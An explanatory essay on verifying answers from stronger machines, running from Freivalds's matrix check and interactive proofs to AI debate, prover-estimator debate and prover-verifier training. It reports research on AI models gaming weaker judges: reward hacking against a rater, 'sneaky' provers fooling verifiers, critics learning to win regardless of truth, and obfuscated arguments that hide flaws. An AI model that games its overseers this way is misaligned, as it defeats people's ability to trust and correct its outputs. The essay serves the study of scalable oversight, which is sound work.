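A *matrix* is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer pairs each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplies the matching entries and adds the results. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top left entry of the product AB is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50).

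Suppose a machine returns (19, 22) and (43, 51) instead. Redoing the multiplication would expose the error, but in 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much cheaper test. The checker tosses a coin for each column and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If both coins come up heads, she gets (1, 1) and does three small calculations:

1. She multiplies B by (1, 1), which just adds up each row, and gets 11 and 15.
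2. She multiplies A by those two numbers and gets 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
3. She multiplies the machine's answer by (1, 1) and gets 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 51 = 94.

For a correct product, the last two results always agree. Here 93 differs from 94, so the machine's answer is wrong somewhere in its second row. If the coin had landed heads and then tails, she would have got 19 and 43 both times and missed the error, because it is in the second column.

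A single trial misses an error at most half the time, however large the matrices are. With the other coins fixed, changing the coin for a wrong entry's column from tails to heads changes the two results for that row by different amounts. The results can't agree in both cases, so at least one side of the coin exposes the error. The probability that twenty independent trials all miss it is at most 1 in 2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

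Multiplying two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices by the ordinary method takes a billion multiplications. A person doing one a second for sixteen hours a day would need about 48 years. Each trial of the check takes about three million steps, so twenty trials at the same pace would take a little under three years. The advantage grows with the size of the matrices.

The checker doesn't have to trust the machine or know its method, but her coin tosses must be unpredictable. If the tosses were known in advance, a machine built to deceive her could put its errors in the columns with tails, where the check would miss them.

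### Questioning a stronger machine

In Freivalds's test the machine only gives an answer. In an *interactive proof*, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, a weak *verifier* also questions a powerful *prover* that may be lying. The verifier should nearly always accept a true claim from an honest prover, and nearly always reject a false claim, whatever the prover does.

Suppose a prover claims that the values of x + y + 3xy add up to 8 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The true total is 0 + 1 + 1 + 5 = 7. With only four terms the verifier could add them herself, but she can also catch the lie like this:

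1. She asks for the total as a formula in x, with both values of y already added in. The correct formula is 5x + 1. Its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 7, so the prover has to send something else, such as 6x + 1, whose values add up to 8.
2. She picks a random number for x, say 10. The prover's formula gives 61, so the prover must now defend the claim that the total is 61 when x is 10. It is really 51.
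3. She asks for a formula in y with x fixed at 10. The correct one is 31y + 10, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, so the prover lies again and sends 41y + 10.
4. She picks a random number for y, say 4. The prover's formula gives 174. She puts x = 10 and y = 4 into the original expression, gets 134, and rejects the claim.

Two different straight lines meet at most once, so a lie turns into a true claim only if the verifier picks the number where they meet. If she chooses at random from a million numbers, the chance of that is at most one in a million. With 100 variables, the sum would have 2¹⁰⁰ terms, far too many for any computer to add one by one. But the verifier would need only 100 such rounds and one calculation with the original expression, and a lie would survive with probability at most one in 10,000.

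Adi Shamir used this method in 1990 to prove that two classes of problems, *IP* and *PSPACE*, are the same. IP contains the yes-or-no problems that a verifier can settle by questioning a prover, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. PSPACE contains those that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, however long it runs. A machine with n bits of memory can go through about 2ⁿ states before it repeats one, so its trace can be too long to follow. Shamir's result means that a verifier could, for example, question a prover to check which player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex on a very large board, without exploring the possible games.

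The theorem allows the prover unlimited computing power, so it doesn't help if no machine can work out who wins. It assumes that the verifier makes no mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) drops that assumption for a person questioning a language model. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check.

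In Freivalds's test, finding false mismatches can be a bigger problem than missing real ones. If the checker overlooks one mismatch in ten, a wrong product passes all twenty trials at most about once in 156,000 attempts. But if her arithmetic creates a false mismatch in one trial out of ten, a correct product passes all twenty only 12% of the time. She would have to redo every failed trial before rejecting a product.

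### Why one step can settle a debate

Few questions people ask AI systems come as formulas. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *AI debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge, a person or another AI system, decides which is right. An opponent that looks for mistakes takes the place of the verifier's random numbers.

Suppose one debater, Alice, says that a program prints "safe" after a trillion steps, and her opponent Bob disagrees. The judge can check only a single step. Alice must state exactly what is in the computer's memory at the halfway point. If her final answer is wrong, there must be a mistake in the first half or the second, and Bob picks the half to dispute. They repeat this process on the disputed half, and after 40 halvings there is one step left for the judge to check.

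Bob can steer towards an incorrect step if and only if Alice is wrong. The judge can therefore rely on the one step Bob chooses, provided Bob was able to find any mistake and wanted to win, but still won't know why the program prints "safe".

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a less formal case, in which one AI system writes a large software change and another reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system goes through the function line by line, and the reviewer disputes a line that calls a library. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the software uses a different version of the library. A person can look up the version in a minute without reading the rest of the code.

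Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* describes the strong theoretical support for the original debate proposal. If the debaters have unlimited computing power, a judge who can take only a feasible number of steps can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is also the class of problems that interactive proofs can settle. But real debaters have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano found that this matters a great deal.

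### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob can win the argument about the trillion-step program because he can run the program and compare its memory with Alice's account. He can't check every argument this way. Suppose Alice claims that a 2,048-bit number, which is really the product of two large primes, has no factors except 1 and itself. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none contains a factor. Fast tests show that the number isn't prime, so both debaters know that one of her claims is false. Bob would have to factor the number to find out which one, and that isn't feasible. Alice divides again whichever range he disputes, and the debate almost certainly ends with a small range that really does contain no factor.

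This is an *obfuscated argument*. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular example would make a debate fail, because Bob could explain to the judge that proving a number composite is much easier than factoring it. They were more worried by debates between people on physics questions. A dishonest debater could repeatedly pick a plausible subclaim that had about an even chance of being false if the main answer was wrong, and argue that it supported the answer. The resulting argument contained mistakes, but neither debater knew where.

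Such an argument looks to the judge much like a long honest one. In both cases one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains a mistake somewhere, and almost any step the judge inspects is correct. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a debate can establish an argument only if the debaters could find a single flaw in it, or if it would take many flaws to make it fail.

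An argument may be too long to follow partly because the reader lacks certain concepts. An expert who has those concepts may reach the conclusion quickly, but the argument can become enormously longer without them, as Boolos's inference does without the notion of an inductive set. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes the same point about AI systems. A computation may be short in the form the system uses, yet too long for even the system to write out in steps that a person can judge.

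### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat these steps on the subclaim she picked, and so on, until a person judges the last one. Alice's reward is larger the further off Bob's probability was, but only if she got the direction right.

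Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about 0.01, so she earns very little from an argument whose flaw she can't locate herself.

The same rule makes things harder for an honest Alice, because Bob can cast doubt on a sound argument by giving low probabilities to many of its parts. The guarantee that she can still win rests on two assumptions:

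- **Provability.** An AI system of Alice's strength can correctly answer every subclaim that comes up.
- **Stability.** Small errors in the subclaims have only a small effect on the conclusion. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong.

Suppose a claim about a drug is true if most of the 99 studies on the drug support it. If 66 do, at least 17 of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, one wrong study is enough to overturn it, and ρ is 50.

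If Alice is right but has only unstable arguments, she still loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their rules can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, and they consider it safer to reject both. The method is also limited in practice because the guarantee against a dishonest Alice holds only on average over many questions, and because the bound on Bob's work grows eightfold with every extra subclaim. For ten subclaims, this growth alone multiplies the bound by about a billion.

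The first version of the paper also contained an error in its main theorem, because it defined stability wrongly. Three experts, who are now among the paper's authors, found the error by reading the proof and corrected it.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), published in October by the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler method. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too unstable, in which case she loses, or picks one of her subclaims at random by a fixed rule. If she falsely says that 66 of the 99 studies support her claim, a subclaim picked at random from those 66 has at least a one-in-four chance of being false. If the studies themselves rest on similar evidence, so that there are three levels, Bob has at least a 1-in-64 chance of catching her on each attempt. About 300 attempts would then catch her with 99% probability, while checking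 the full argument would mean checking nearly a million items at the bottom level. Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every question.

Li and colleagues also prove that no other set of rules can do much better if it uses people only as a source of yes-or-no judgments. In an ordinary mathematical proof, every step has to be right, so ρ equals the number of steps and random sampling saves no work. Proofs therefore need a proof assistant that checks every line, as the Riemann proof had, while debate suits conclusions that rest on many independent pieces of evidence.

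### Training AI systems to be easy to check

How well people can check an answer also depends on how it is written. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. They report that its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible, though the answers were still right. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate as the training went on.

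The researchers then added a much smaller model as a verifier and trained the two in turns. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The large model received rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although they had taken no part in the training.

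The helpful model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness, a loss called the *legibility tax*. The training worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the large model's computing power, but failed at a ten-thousandth and when the two models were the same size. The sneaky solutions also became harder for people to see through, although the researchers warn that this part of the human test had design flaws.

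This partly answers Gamburd's complaint that nothing in an AI system's training favours a readable proof, because developers can reward solutions that are easy to check. But such a solution need not describe how the model found its answer. The method also needed problems with known answers, and it used grade-school problems, whose solutions are far shorter and simpler than a 166-page proof.

More recent experiments have used debate in training. Developers often train one AI system on another's ratings, and the system being trained may learn to exploit the rater's mistakes. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's ratings rose while the share of correct answers fell.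 When the same model also played a critic that attacked its solutions, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher with the critic, at 74.7% compared with 72.6%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%.

In early runs, the critic learned to write longer and longer objections and soon won nearly every debate, whether or not the solution was right. The researchers had to limit it to 150 words, and they think that without some such restriction, critics will probably learn to fool the judge. The limit can also cut short a good objection that needs more words.

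### People and weaker AI systems as judges

The two most recent studies of debate without training reached different conclusions about whether it helps AI judges, but together they suggest when it does. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), weaker models judged stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic clearly improved the judgments in three of five pairs of models, mainly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge tested its objections instead of repeating them. Further rounds of argument didn't improve the judgments. The researchers say that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

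Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people in several conditions, as well as AI judges. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In a comparison condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser that defended one of the statements, whether or not it was true.

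| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, debate and then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

The gain for people is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because those who read a debate happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. The figures match 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, which could easily be luck. The better evidence is that more people switched to the right answer than away from it. The voting result regroups answers from people in the debate and discussion conditions, so it isn't a separate confirmation.

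The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance as well. But when three copies of it discussed a debate, Carro and colleagues found that a copy that alone held the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, while a copy that alone held the wrong one corrected itself only 18% of the time. With three different models, the pattern reversed. This is a reason to avoid filling a panel of AI judges with copies of one model.

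### Research judgment, goals and values

Checking works best when people can state exactly what they want and test whether they have it. A matrix product and a formal theorem meet both conditions. A research proposal meets neither, since the only way to test whether it deserves a year's work is to do the work, and even then nobody sees what the rejected proposals would have produced.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models make this kind of choice. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers felt confident. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers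 in 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored so close to 50% that they may have been guessing.

For people, Baig and colleagues estimated 77%. They took a score for each proposal from a randomly chosen researcher who had not been part of the discussion that produced the label, then counted how often the preferred proposal had the higher score. Agreement was 83% when they used only researchers who had scored both proposals, but they could do this for just 50 pairs. Before the discussions and the filtering, agreement was only 53%, so experts agree much less on ordinary proposals.

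A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that either they or the models had enough time and information to form a considered opinion. A more basic problem is that the test measures agreement with experts, so a model with better judgment than the experts would lose marks wherever it disagreed with them. AlphaZero's best moves also looked wrong to grandmasters, but its wins could show that the moves were good.

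Models do much better when research judgment can be scored. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and measured how much computing power their experiments needed to reach a given score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much as the best human expert on each problem. But Sherburn chose the problems. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026), the newest models designed better political science studies than a leading scholar had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

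Goals and values are harder to check than research proposals, because agreement among experts wouldn't settle them. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a new bus timetable. A program can check in seconds that no driver works more than nine hours and no bus is in two places at once. A debate could help a councillor find out how many night-shift nurses would lose their last bus home. But no check can settle whether a quicker journey for 20,000 commuters justifies that loss. And the timetable would pass every check that was run if nobody thought to ask about the nurses.
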